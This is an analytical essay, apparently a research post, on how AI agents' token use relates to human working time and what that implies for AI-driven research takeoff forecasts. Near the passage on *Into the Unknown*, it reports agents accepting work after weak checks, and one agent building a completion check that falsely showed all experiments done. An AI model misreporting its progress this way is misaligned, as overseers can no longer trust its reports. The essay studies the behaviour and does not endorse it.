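The 3% figure covers only successful runs, which are probably on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and a company also has to pay for failures. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 50 computational maths problems and found that the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. If the same ratio holds for METR's tasks, a model that succeeds half the time costs 3% of the human cost for each success and 7.5% for the accompanying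 failure, or about a tenth in total. That's still cheap, provided someone can tell the successes from the failures without redoing the work. Other weaknesses of the 3% figure are harder to quantify. The models ran inside different agent software, which makes them harder to compare, and nobody asked them to economise, so the true minimum may be lower.

Ord had used a METR chart to argue the opposite, that the hourly cost of frontier AI is rising. The chart shows each model's horizon under a cap on spending per task, with every unfinished run counted as a failure. Ord divided the cap at which the horizon levels off by the horizon itself. But the cap has to be high enough for the longest tasks that a model solves, not just the typical ones. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, yet its horizon reached that range only with a cap of more than $10. In effect, Ord's method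 divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. Redwood's correction is convincing for tasks near the horizon, but it does not settle what happens well beyond it, where Ord and Greenblatt both expect poor returns.

A constant ratio across successive models also doesn't mean that one model could do ten times as much with ten times the tokens. If, as Greenblatt guesses, each doubling of task length past the bend multiplies the cost per human hour by 4, Redwood's 3% ratio would reach 100% when tasks are about 5.8 times as long. A company willing to pay human wages could then extend a model from eight-hour tasks to about 46-hour tasks, but would need a better model for longer tasks at that price.

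### Tokens per task and horizons per budget

In July 2026, AISI compared tokens with human time directly. For each task that an agent had solved, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used against the time a skilled person would take. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, with 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks, with 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. (In a capture-the-flag task, an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.) In both sets, tokens rise roughly in proportion to human time. Since this is true even of the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI concludes that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and that agents aren't merely wasting more tokens on longer tasks.

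How long an AI thinks about a single task is loosely related to how long the task would take a human. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), experts' difficulty ratings for 500 coding tasks only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used, with a rank correlation of 0.32. About one in nine of the tasks rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. A forecaster adding up thousands of tasks can tolerate this variation as long as the average ratio of tokens to human working time stays steady.

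A steady rate can be consistent with another AISI result. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from earlier in 2026, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This doesn't necessarily mean that each extra token replaces less human time. Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 minutes, and an agent always needs 20,000 tokens per minute of human work. It solves one task with 20,000 tokens, two with 40,000 and three with 80,000. Every doubling of the budget adds 12.5 points, although the number of tokens per human minute stays the same. The curve is logarithmic only because each task takes a person twice as long as the one before.

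Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, examined the individual tasks behind such averages. They found that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, as one would expect if each task had a definite size.

AISI also estimated time horizons on its cyber tasks at several budgets, counting only the successes that came within each budget. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 7 times the length for 20 times the tokens:

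β = log 7 / log 20 = 0.65

At this elasticity, a task twice as long needs 2.9 times the tokens. The token budget per human hour rises from 1.25 million at the 2-hour horizon to 3.6 million at the 14-hour horizon. For a single recent model, whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, β is 0.60.

Neither figure matches the steady rate that the view requires, but an average over a twentyfold range can hide a change in the rate. The frontier figures would also fit a β of 1 up to about 10 million tokens and 8 hours, followed by Greenblatt's rate, at which doubling the length takes 8 times the compute. Horizons measured at budgets in between would show whether the curve has this shape.

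The elasticity also seems to be rising. The frontier trend in AISI's horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the high budget and 67 to 91 days at the low one. The gap between the two horizons so widens with each new model, which adds roughly 0.05 to 0.07 to β every month. If that continued, β would reach 1 over this range of budgets in five to seven months. Two trend lines through about a year of models are weak evidence for this extrapolation, though the direction is what Greenblatt's picture predicts.

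Other work supports the idea that better models stay on the straight line for longer. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on individual tasks and found that newer ones gained mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably. They saved tokens less consistently, using significantly fewer on four of six benchmarks. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) adds that some models now keep improving with compute far beyond the most they used on any one task in training. Tillman considers this a recent development that AI companies are still learning to exploit.

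### Which way AISI's exponent runs

In a footnote, AISI says tokens and human time follow a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but it doesn't specify which quantity is a power of the other. Its chart plots tokens against human time, so the footnote most naturally means that tokens rise as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. Long tasks would then use the same number of tokens per hour of human time as short ones, or fewer. β, the exponent when time is written as a power of tokens, would be the inverse, 1.0 to 1.4.

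The same footnote illustrates the law with round numbers that don't fit this reading. A one-minute task costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. From a minute to an hour, human time rises 60-fold and tokens about a thousandfold, so tokens rise as human time to the power

log 1,000 / log 60 = 1.7

From an hour to a 40-hour week, the power is 1.9. If AISI instead means that human time rises as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0, then β is 0.7 to 1.0 and tokens rise as time to the power 1.0 to 1.4. The stated exponent is then much closer to the illustration. The table shows what each version implies, including how many tokens a month of human work takes if an hour takes a million.

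| Version | Tokens rise as human time to the power | Rise in tokens from a minute to an hour | β | Tokens for a 170-hour month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens as a power of time | 0.7 to 1.0 | 18 to 60 times | 1.0 to 1.4 | 36 million to 170 million |
| Time as a power of tokens | 1.0 to 1.4 | 60 to 350 times | 0.7 to 1.0 | 170 million to 1.5 billion |
| AISI's frontier horizons | 1.5 | 550 times | 0.65 | 2.7 billion |
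| AISI's illustration | 1.7 | 1,000 times | 0.6 | 5.8 billion |

AISI has not settled the question in print, and its footnote lists the underlying work as forthcoming. McFadyen and colleagues don't fit tokens to human time, and the abstract by Jorgensen and colleagues gives no such exponent. Human time seems more likely to be a power of tokens. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, the natural reading of the chart puts an hour-long task at 300,000 tokens at most, too few to be described as millions. With a β of 0.7, the hour-long task takes 1.7 million. The horizon results also favour a β below 1, although they measure the token budget needed for 80% reliability rather than the fewest tokens used in a recorded success.

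The fitted exponent can also be misleading, because when points scatter widely around a line, fitting tokens to time gives a different line from fitting time to tokens. The two exponents multiply to R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) rather than to 1, so both can be below 1.

For example, Holmes and Schmitt used maths problems to test the mathematician Timothy Gowers's hypothesis that the effort machines need rises faster with difficulty than the effort people need. For 20 of 25 models, they found the reverse. The tokens a model wrote per correct answer rose as human time to a power below 1, between 0.47 and 0.81 for four of the strongest models. For GPT-5.4 the power was 0.64, with an R² of 0.54. Inverting that power gives a β of 1.55, which looks like increasing returns, but fitting human time to tokens with the same data would give 0.84 (0.54/0.64), which looks like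 diminishing returns.

Holmes and Schmitt's fits also leave out any problem that a model failed more than half the time. When they relaxed this rule to include harder problems, GPT-5.4's power rose to 0.75, and when they tightened it, the power fell to 0.51. Their human times come from the five fastest solvers of each problem, measured from its publication. The study is good evidence that long problems needn't take a disproportionate amount of thinking for a model that can solve them, but it can't show how much thinking problems take near the limit of a model's ability.

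Selection can also make both long and short tasks look cheap in AISI's cheapest runs, which biases the comparison between them in opposite directions. Agents may solve only the long tasks that happen to suit them. Short tasks are also affected, because many models can solve them and the lowest cost among many runs is likely to be unusually low.

The large uncertainty in token counts matters less when converted to money. In one AISI test reported in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80. At that price, even the 5.8 billion tokens in the table's last row would cost about $4,600, compared with $25,500 for a month of a person's time at $150 an hour. AI labour could therefore be cheap even if β is well below 1, provided the power law extends to month-long work. That extension is doubtful for research, since *When Agents Slow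 Down* (2026) finds much weaker returns for agents than for people on open-ended problems.

### From tokens per second to hours of work

A cruder conversion, from the time of OpenAI's o1, compares speeds without considering tasks. A large model writes about 100 tokens per second and can run around the clock, so it can produce 8.64 million tokens a day. If a person thinks at 1 token per second for eight hours, that is 28,800 tokens a day. The model's daily output is 300 times as large because it is 100 times as fast and runs three times as long.

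This ratio compares how fast a model and a person produce text. It also measures how fast they do research only if the model needs no more tokens than a person for the same work. The human speed is an assumption too, and using the 11 or 12 tokens per second implied by AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* would reduce the ratio from 300 to about 26.

AISI's figure of 1.25 million tokens per human hour counts the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Applying it only to the text a model writes would therefore understate the human work the model does. By that calculation, a model that writes 8.64 million tokens a day would seem to do about seven hours of human work, a little less than one person. The text read adds up quickly because an agent works in turns, and at each turn it rereads the history of the run, including its earlier reasoning and the output of its programs. If every turn adds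 1,000 tokens to this history, ten turns use 55,000 tokens in total and a hundred turns use about 5 million, which is 92 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps.

Chips can process existing text many tokens at a time, but a model has to write its own text in sequence, so the total number of tokens doesn't determine how long a run takes. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, attributes the high cost of agents to the tokens they read. Agents re-reading their history may also help explain why AISI's illustration rises so steeply while Holmes and Schmitt, who count only the tokens that models write, find a gentle slope. Re-reading has less effect in long runs, because agent software replaces old history with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues summarized the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

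The 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how far off both shortcuts can be. The model spent around 10 hours on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Dividing its tokens by 100 per second would give 278 hours. A model writing at that speed could have produced at most 3.6 million tokens in 10 hours, so nearly all the rest must have been text it read. The run completed 22 of 32 steps, which *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* equates to roughly 6 hours of an expert's work, so the agent was slower than the expert. If it kept up this pace around the clock, it would do about 14 hours of expert work a day, which is 1.8 times what a person does in eight hours, not 300 times.

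That is one run by a since-surpassed model, on a task where an agent may spend much of its time waiting for other software. A sounder estimate divides only the written tokens by the writing speed, adds programs' response time, and compares the total with a person's time on the same work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) estimates run times this way for agents that operate a desktop computer. Anthropic's Opus wrote 1,795 tokens per task, which takes 18 seconds at 100 tokens per second. The published median for people on the original version of the benchmark is 112 seconds. Counting only writing time, the model is about 6 times as fast as a person, because it writes 100 times as fast as the assumed human speed of thought but uses 16 times as many tokens. Waiting for the computer lowers the ratio further.

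## The view that returns to thinking flatten before they reach researcher-months

Takeoff models count labour in months and years, so a forecaster who has measured a conversion rate on short tasks, such as a simulated attack that takes an expert six hours, has to assume that the rate also holds on much longer ones, such as a three-month research project. The opposing view is that it doesn't hold, because an AI model's score flattens after some hours or days of work, while people keep improving for weeks.

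People who doubt the steady rate usually start from the shape of published curves. Success often rises with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each equal gain requires multiplying the tokens by the same factor. Toby Ord compared several such curves in October 2025 and found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly takes a model from about 20% to about 80% on a benchmark. That is 30 points for every factor of ten, so each further 10 points requires 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as much compute.

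A logarithmic curve alone is not an argument against a steady rate, since the invented benchmark of eight tasks had such a curve at a constant number of tokens per human minute. A ceiling is a bigger problem, because human-equivalent time stops growing there and the time elasticity β falls to zero.

### Paying for ability at every use

Ord also makes an argument about cost that doesn't depend on a ceiling. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. By Ord's account, the reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) that produced the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training. Most of the improvement came from letting the model write far more before answering, about 30 times as much in one example. If a company needs that improvement in all its work, its running costs rise 30-fold, and it can't spread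 that cost by selling more of the service.

In a takeoff, a company that had its AI researchers think for longer could run fewer of them. Ord cites estimates that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference to match the effect of 100 times as much training. A company that could run 30,000 AI researchers might match its next model by having the current one think 1,000 times as long, but it could then run only 30 researchers.

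Greenblatt replies that much of the extra spending goes on larger jobs, for which a person would also charge more. That reply holds as long as the model stays in its linear range. Ord's comparisons suggest that the cost of a given ability falls with each new model. On two benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as the later GPT-5 to reach the same score. So the cost recurs, but it shrinks as models improve, and a company that can wait for the next model has less reason to pay it.

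### Where agents fall behind people

The best-known evidence for a ceiling, now dated, comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. Wijk and colleagues at METR published it in 2024. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and ran agents built on the models of the time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

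However, Wijk and colleagues divided the larger time budgets into separate attempts and counted only the best one. An expert's score at 32 hours is therefore the best of four eight-hour attempts, while an agent's is the best of many shorter runs, some only half an hour long. These scores depend on how much the attempts vary, so they can't show that a person keeps improving over four working days, or that an agent stops improving during one long run. The comparison between two and eight hours is better evidence of whether people keep improving, because each expert worked for the full eight hours.

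The NanoGPT measurements that METR published in July 2026 bear more directly on the question. Volunteers in the NanoGPT contest have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent around 140 hours on six improvements that together gained 9.8%. From this and other estimates, METR calculated that each 1% of speed-up took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost barely changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so the returns to people's work were surprisingly steady.

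METR then let six models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record and spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when measured again. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, as much as one or two human contributions. Their expenditure horizons, the largest budgets at which they did at least as well as people, were $3,300 and $2,300. At $150 an hour, those budgets would buy 22 and 15 hours of a person's time, a small part of a working month.

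METR also calculated the horizons for two other prices of human progress. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the agent's gain at that budget, and so three points on its own curve:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that budget | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
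| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained 0.92% with its first $2,300 and almost nothing with the next $7,100. The last figure for Opus 4.8 lies beyond METR's $10,000 limit, so it probably depends on the assumption that the curve stays flat. Once a curve is this flat, the horizon is roughly the agent's final gain multiplied by the human price, so an error in that price changes the horizon by about the same percentage.

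The estimated price of a 1% gain is probably too low, because one of the two contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. Adding this to the average of 24 hours that the pair reported per improvement would raise the price to about $5,400. The horizons would then be roughly 50 hours for Opus 4.8 and 33 hours for GPT-5.5, still well short of a month.

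Other features of the test make the agents look better or worse than they are. Experiments took up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, probably because the agents had 32 chips and used them wastefully. Cheaper experiments would shift the agents' curves to the left but wouldn't raise the plateau. Earlier agents had also contributed to the starting record, which left less for new ones to find. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described most of what the agents did as fiddling with knobs. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of the program, largely by trying different combinations of a few settings.

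### Why a second run adds so little

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, it's natural to ask why a company can't run it twice and get twice the gain. The apple-picking model of Cunningham and Shetty, in which a robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, was meant to answer this. With q for the share of apples within the robot's reach, their equation is

apples left = q · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

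Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The person and the robot both deplete the lower branches (the first term), but only the person depletes the upper ones (the second term).

Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples and r_A is 0.1 per hour, while r_H is 0.01 per hour for the whole tree. After ten hours the robot has picked 19% of the apples and the person 10%. They are level at 29% after 34 hours, so the robot's horizon is 34 hours. In another 34 hours the robot adds only about 1 point, because it has already picked nearly all the apples it can reach, while the person adds about 20. Two robots do no better than one robot working twice as long.

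The apple-picking model gives a very different takeoff forecast from the usual research equation. In that equation, AI labour is part of L and speeds up progress for as long as the company runs it. In the apple-picking model, a new AI system brings a one-time gain, after which progress returns to the human rate until a better system arrives. AI research can still become self-accelerating, but only if each generation finds enough improvements to extend the next generation's reach by more than its own was extended. In terms of the time horizon, a doubling has to lead to more than one further doubling. Whether it does depends on how many easy improvements remain to be found.

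The model leaves out two things that would increase the agents' contribution. It assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements for agents to find, although a new training method usually comes with settings to tune. It also ignores the help that agents give to people. Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. METR's later measurements were below both figures.

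### Lack of ability, lost context and stopping early

A curve can flatten even when the model hasn't reached the limit of its ability. The agent may have lost track of its work as the history of the run grew, or it may have stopped trying. The distinction matters to forecasters because only a better model can fix a lack of ability, whereas better software around the same model might help the agent keep track of its work or keep going.

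The logs from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) show agents stopping early. The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on which researchers had spent months. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Claude Opus 4.8, and chips for experiments. One spent just over a third of the credit and the other 40%, although both could see their balance and their instructions encouraged them to use it. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

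The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, which meant rejection for both. The agents still had money left, and Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day, but neither paper became acceptable. A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, acted as reviewer and over fifteen rounds never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the designs that the reviewer had criticised. So they had the money and criticism they needed to start again, but lacked the judgement to do so.

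Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The experiment is also one of the few on work that takes people months. A forecaster who counted six days of agent time as months of research because the agent types quickly would have been badly wrong here.

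METR's NanoGPT agents had less opportunity to give up, because their software prompted them to continue until they had used a large token budget. Their curves still flattened, so stopping early can't be the whole explanation.

The effect of lost context is harder to isolate. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent running GPT-5 received the code and data of five award-winning papers, without the papers' own methods, and tried to beat the earlier methods. It succeeded in one run out of 15. Most gains came early and typically ended after about nine hours, which *ResearchGym* links to the build-up of context. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the scores didn't improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. But a resumed run keeps the old run's plan and cluttered context, so this experiment can't show whether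 the agent was confused by that context or simply unable to do better.

Two further results from the same study suggest that the agent lacked the ability. A fresh run has no clutter, yet in more than 20 runs on one task the agent always arrived at the same basic recipe under different names. And when Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the key idea of the missing method, it still fell short of earlier methods. In one case it understood the idea but wrote a data generator that never produced any data. More thinking about the research question wouldn't fix that engineering failure. However, the agent used a 2025 model. A year later, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues handled nearly all of their engineering without help but failed at choosing what to do.

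Nine hours of running time also includes much less than nine hours of thinking. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that $10 paid for the agent to read about 40 million tokens and write 0.4 million. At 100 tokens per second, writing 0.4 million tokens would take 67 minutes. The agent must have spent most of a 12-hour run waiting for experiments or other software, so the plateau after nine hours may correspond to about an hour of its own reasoning and writing.

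*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues), a larger study from October 2026, let agents work for as long as they chose. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. The researchers relaunched an agent up to five times if it judged its own work incomplete. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions.

Lee and colleagues then checked whether longer runs tended to score higher, using Somers' D, a statistic that ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if they do. Among runs by the same agent, it was −0.06 for the scientific conditions, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.14. Between different agents on the same paper, it was clearly negative, at −0.32, but mainly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

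These comparisons are observational, and the first could easily hide a benefit from longer work. An agent's runs were on different papers, and harder papers may both take longer and earn lower scores. If so, extra time could help on every paper and still show no overall relationship. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign different budgets to the same agent on the same problem.

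Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' logs and found that in 58 the agent had accepted its own work after only weak checks. In 34, it had noticed an unmet requirement and written up the shortfall, or settled for a poor solution, when it could have tried to fix the problem. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built a completion check from that schedule. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments finished, and the agent relied on it from then on. More hours don't help an agent that believes it has finished. A separate program that compares the results with the original plan would have caught this mistake, so part of the plateau on such tasks may disappear without a better model.

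### Kokotajlo's two lines

Even if today's agents do level off, a forecaster needs to know what happens as the ceiling rises. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, has a toy model in which the AI's disadvantage on long tasks vanishes altogether. He treats both performances as straight lines over working time t:

s_H(t) = p_H + g_H · t

s_A(t) = p_A + g_A · t

The AI starts higher (p_A is above p_H) because it knows more, but the person improves faster (g_H is above g_A). The lines cross at

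t* = (p_A − p_H) / (g_H − g_A)

and t* is the AI's horizon, up to which it is ahead. Say the AI starts 20 points ahead and the person gains 10 points an hour. If the AI gains 5 points an hour, its horizon is 4 hours. At 9 points an hour the horizon is 20 hours, at 9.9 it is 200, and at 10 the lines never cross. A modest and steady improvement in the AI's slope therefore makes the horizon grow faster and faster until it is infinite. Kokotajlo offers this as an intuition for why METR's time-horizon trend should eventually outpace an exponential.

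A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website objected to the model's straight lines, arguing that success tends to rise with the logarithm of compute and then hits a ceiling, which the commenter expects any finite mind to have. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines are an oversimplification and that the curves for both people and AI eventually level off. But he had tried curved versions in an interactive form of the model and reported that they led to the same qualitative conclusion.

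For logarithmic curves he is right. Replacing t with log₁₀ t in both lines gives

log₁₀ t* = (p_A − p_H) / (g_H − g_A)

where p is now the score after one hour and g the gain from each tenfold increase in time. If the AI is 5 points ahead after one hour and a person gains 10 points per tenfold increase, an AI that gains 5 has a horizon of 10 hours. One that gains 7.5 has a horizon of 100 hours, and one that gains 8.75 has a horizon of 10,000. The horizon shoots up even more abruptly than with straight lines.

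*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies the same idea to METR's data. It fits one reliability curve to the people who attempted METR's tasks and another to each model, both against the logarithm of task length, and takes the point where the curves cross as the model's horizon. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. Over the same period, the new measure doubled every 1.9 months and the 50% horizon every 6.8 months. According to an addendum, Claude Opus 4.5's slope had effectively matched the human slope, which would make its horizon infinite.

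This does not mean that Opus 4.5 could do any job a person can. METR considers its human baseline weak because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. Extended to month-long tasks, the human curve predicts a success rate of about 3%, which is easy to beat. The curves support the arithmetic of Kokotajlo's model, but they don't test its assumption about returns to thinking, because the horizontal axis is again task length rather than thinking time.

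The reply understates how much ceilings matter. In the apple-picking example, the person can eventually pick every apple, but the robot can reach only some of them. Raising the robot's reach from 30% of the apples to 90% lengthens its horizon from 34 hours to 230, and raising it to 99% lengthens it to 461. The horizon becomes infinite only when the robot can reach every apple, and there is no sudden jump before then. The robot's early speed has little effect. If it picks ten times as fast but reaches no higher, its horizon is 36 hours instead of 34.

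So Kokotajlo's conclusion still holds in one sense when the curves flatten: the horizon becomes infinite once the AI's ceiling is as high as the person's, provided the AI gets there no more slowly. But the condition is now about ceilings, and an improvement in the slope on short tasks doesn't show that the AI's ceiling is about to reach the human level. The forecast of a rapidly accelerating horizon therefore doesn't hold for every pair of curves.

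An infinite horizon would also not determine the conversion rate into researcher-time. An AI with one would do at least as well as a person on every equal budget, but each of its hours could be worth one human hour or fifty. A takeoff could start without an infinite horizon. The same commenter thought that an AI with a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might already count as a superhuman coder, and Kokotajlo called that a reasonable view, which can be represented in the AI Futures Model by changing its settings.

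### Whether long reasoning slows a takeoff

Soon after OpenAI released o1, some people drew a reassuring conclusion from logarithmic returns. *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that dependence on long chains of thought ("cot"), the reasoning that a model writes out, makes a takeoff more gradual. If performance rises with the logarithm of both training compute and inference compute, a company can preview its next model by giving the present one 100 times the inference compute. Dangerous or useful abilities would first appear in a slow, expensive form and become cheap only later, so a newly trained model would bring fewer surprises.

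A "slower" takeoff here is one in which AI takes longer to go from below human ability to far above it. It can still begin earlier than a fast one because, as commenters on the post pointed out, a company that can make its AI more capable by paying for more inference may well get to human-level AI sooner.

The main answer in the comments is that long reasoning doesn't take a machine long. One commenter argued that if someone can solve a problem in a month, a less able person who has failed at it for 20 years probably won't succeed in 40, and that returns to thinking should run out for a model in the same way. If a model is 300 times as fast as a person, as the comparison of token speeds implies, it gets through 20 years of human thought, or about 200 million tokens, in about 24 days. On this reasoning, a model either solves the problem in less than a month or never solves it, so long thinking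 doesn't stretch the takeoff over years.

The answer relies on that 300-fold speed. Models that solve a problem are often faster than people, but Claude Opus 4.6 was slower than an expert on the simulated network attack. The answer also addresses only waiting time. A company that needs 200 million tokens per problem can work on far fewer problems at once, so Ord's point about paying at every use still applies.

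Another objection is that, with logarithmic returns, a discovery that makes inference 100 times as efficient has the same effect as 100 times the computing power, and it could arrive overnight. The scaling curves of today's methods would then give a lower bound on progress but no upper bound. If AI researchers are good at finding such improvements, the first one could end the gradual path that the post describes.

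The flattening of score curves also weakens the case for a gradual takeoff. A company can preview its next model's abilities by giving the current model more inference, but only if the current model keeps improving. If the current model has a ceiling, some of the next model's abilities will be out of its reach at any inference budget and will appear suddenly when training ends. One commenter argued that no amount of inference would enable GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Others replied that GPT-2 had never learned to reason at length and that a model of its size might do much better with such training. In that case, its ceiling could have jumped without any increase in size, and running the old version for longer would not have revealed this in advance.

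## The view that many short runs beat a few long ones

When an agent's score levels off, its developers can stop it and use the rest of the budget for a fresh run, which might take a better approach from the start. If that works well, a ceiling on single runs matters less to a takeoff forecast, because a company could divide its computing power among many short runs and end each one before its progress slows.

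### The best length for a run

Take a pass-or-fail task on which anyone can see when a run has succeeded. A company has a total budget B and divides it into runs of length t, each of which succeeds with probability p(t), independently of the others. The probability that all B/t runs fail is

(1 − p(t))^(B/t)

Taking the logarithm gives (B/t) · ln(1 − p(t)), so for any budget the best length is the one that maximizes

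−ln(1 − p(t)) / t

This expression is the average completion rate over a run, where the completion rate is the chance per hour that a run succeeds, given that it hasn't yet. Adding up the completion rate over the whole run gives −ln(1 − p(t)), and dividing by t gives the average per hour. The company should choose the run length that makes this average highest.

If the completion rate is constant, run length makes no difference. An agent that has worked for ten hours is no closer to success than one that has just started, so ten one-hour runs are as good as one ten-hour run. If the rate falls from the start, perhaps because agents commit to a plan early and rarely abandon a bad one, shorter runs are always better. If it rises, because each step builds on the last, a single run that uses the whole budget is best.

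Agents also have a start-up cost, since they need time to read the instructions and explore the files before they can succeed at anything. With a constant completion rate after that, one long run is best because it pays the start-up cost only once. With a falling rate, the best length is somewhere in between. Suppose start-up takes one hour, and for longer runs

p(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5·√(t − 1))

With a budget of 16 hours, the company has these options:

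| Length of each run | Number of runs | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 8 | 39.3% | 98.2% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 57.9% | 96.9% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 73.4% | 92.9% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 85.6% | 85.6% |

A 16-hour run is about twice as likely to succeed as a two-hour run, but it takes eight times as long. For this curve, the best run length is always twice the start-up time.

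Computer scientists studied the same problem in the early 1990s for Las Vegas algorithms, which always give a correct answer but take an unpredictable time to find it. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that if the distribution of running times is known, the fastest strategy on average is to stop every unfinished attempt at the same cutoff and start again. The expected total time is the average time spent per attempt divided by the chance that an attempt finishes before the cutoff. This differs slightly from the formula above because an attempt that succeeds early doesn't use its full time. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) applies the result to training a small neural network and finds a best cutoff of 418 passes through the data, with an expected total of 547. Restarting reduces the expected total time if, at some point, an unfinished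 attempt is likely to need more time on average than a new one would.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also had a strategy for unknown distributions. It uses runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, with longer runs increasingly rare. Its expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. However, *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) notes that it can be slower than never restarting, for example when an algorithm always takes the same time. Luby and Ertel later studied the version with many processors. According to *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), they found that a fixed cutoff is still optimal under certain assumptions.

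Adding more short runs doesn't help with a task that needs more time than the longest run allows. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which applies restart theory to AI agents, proves that for any schedule of runs shorter than the full budget, there are tasks on which the schedule never succeeds but one uninterrupted run sometimes does. If a research problem takes at least three weeks of connected work, a thousand one-week runs will all fail. To convert short runs into researcher-months, a forecaster therefore has to make an assumption about the work, such as that it divides into shorter pieces.

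Independence is another strong assumption. Extra runs add little if, as in *ResearchGym*, they keep arriving at the same recipe.

### Restarting agents in practice

Measurements on agents look like the case with a start-up cost. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates how restarting 47 failed runs at different points would have changed the chance of success within the same total budget. Restarting every run at step 10 is too early because it throws away runs that would have succeeded, and step 50 is too late because the new run has too little budget left. Language models acting as judges also tended to restart late, at step 39 on average for GPT-5.5 and step 44 for OpenAI's o3.

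The amount of work already finished also affects whether restarting saves energy. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), restarting after an early failure used 22% less energy per successful goal than resuming, partly because resumed runs failed more often. After a late failure, resuming used 24% less than restarting, because a restarted agent had to repeat so much work.

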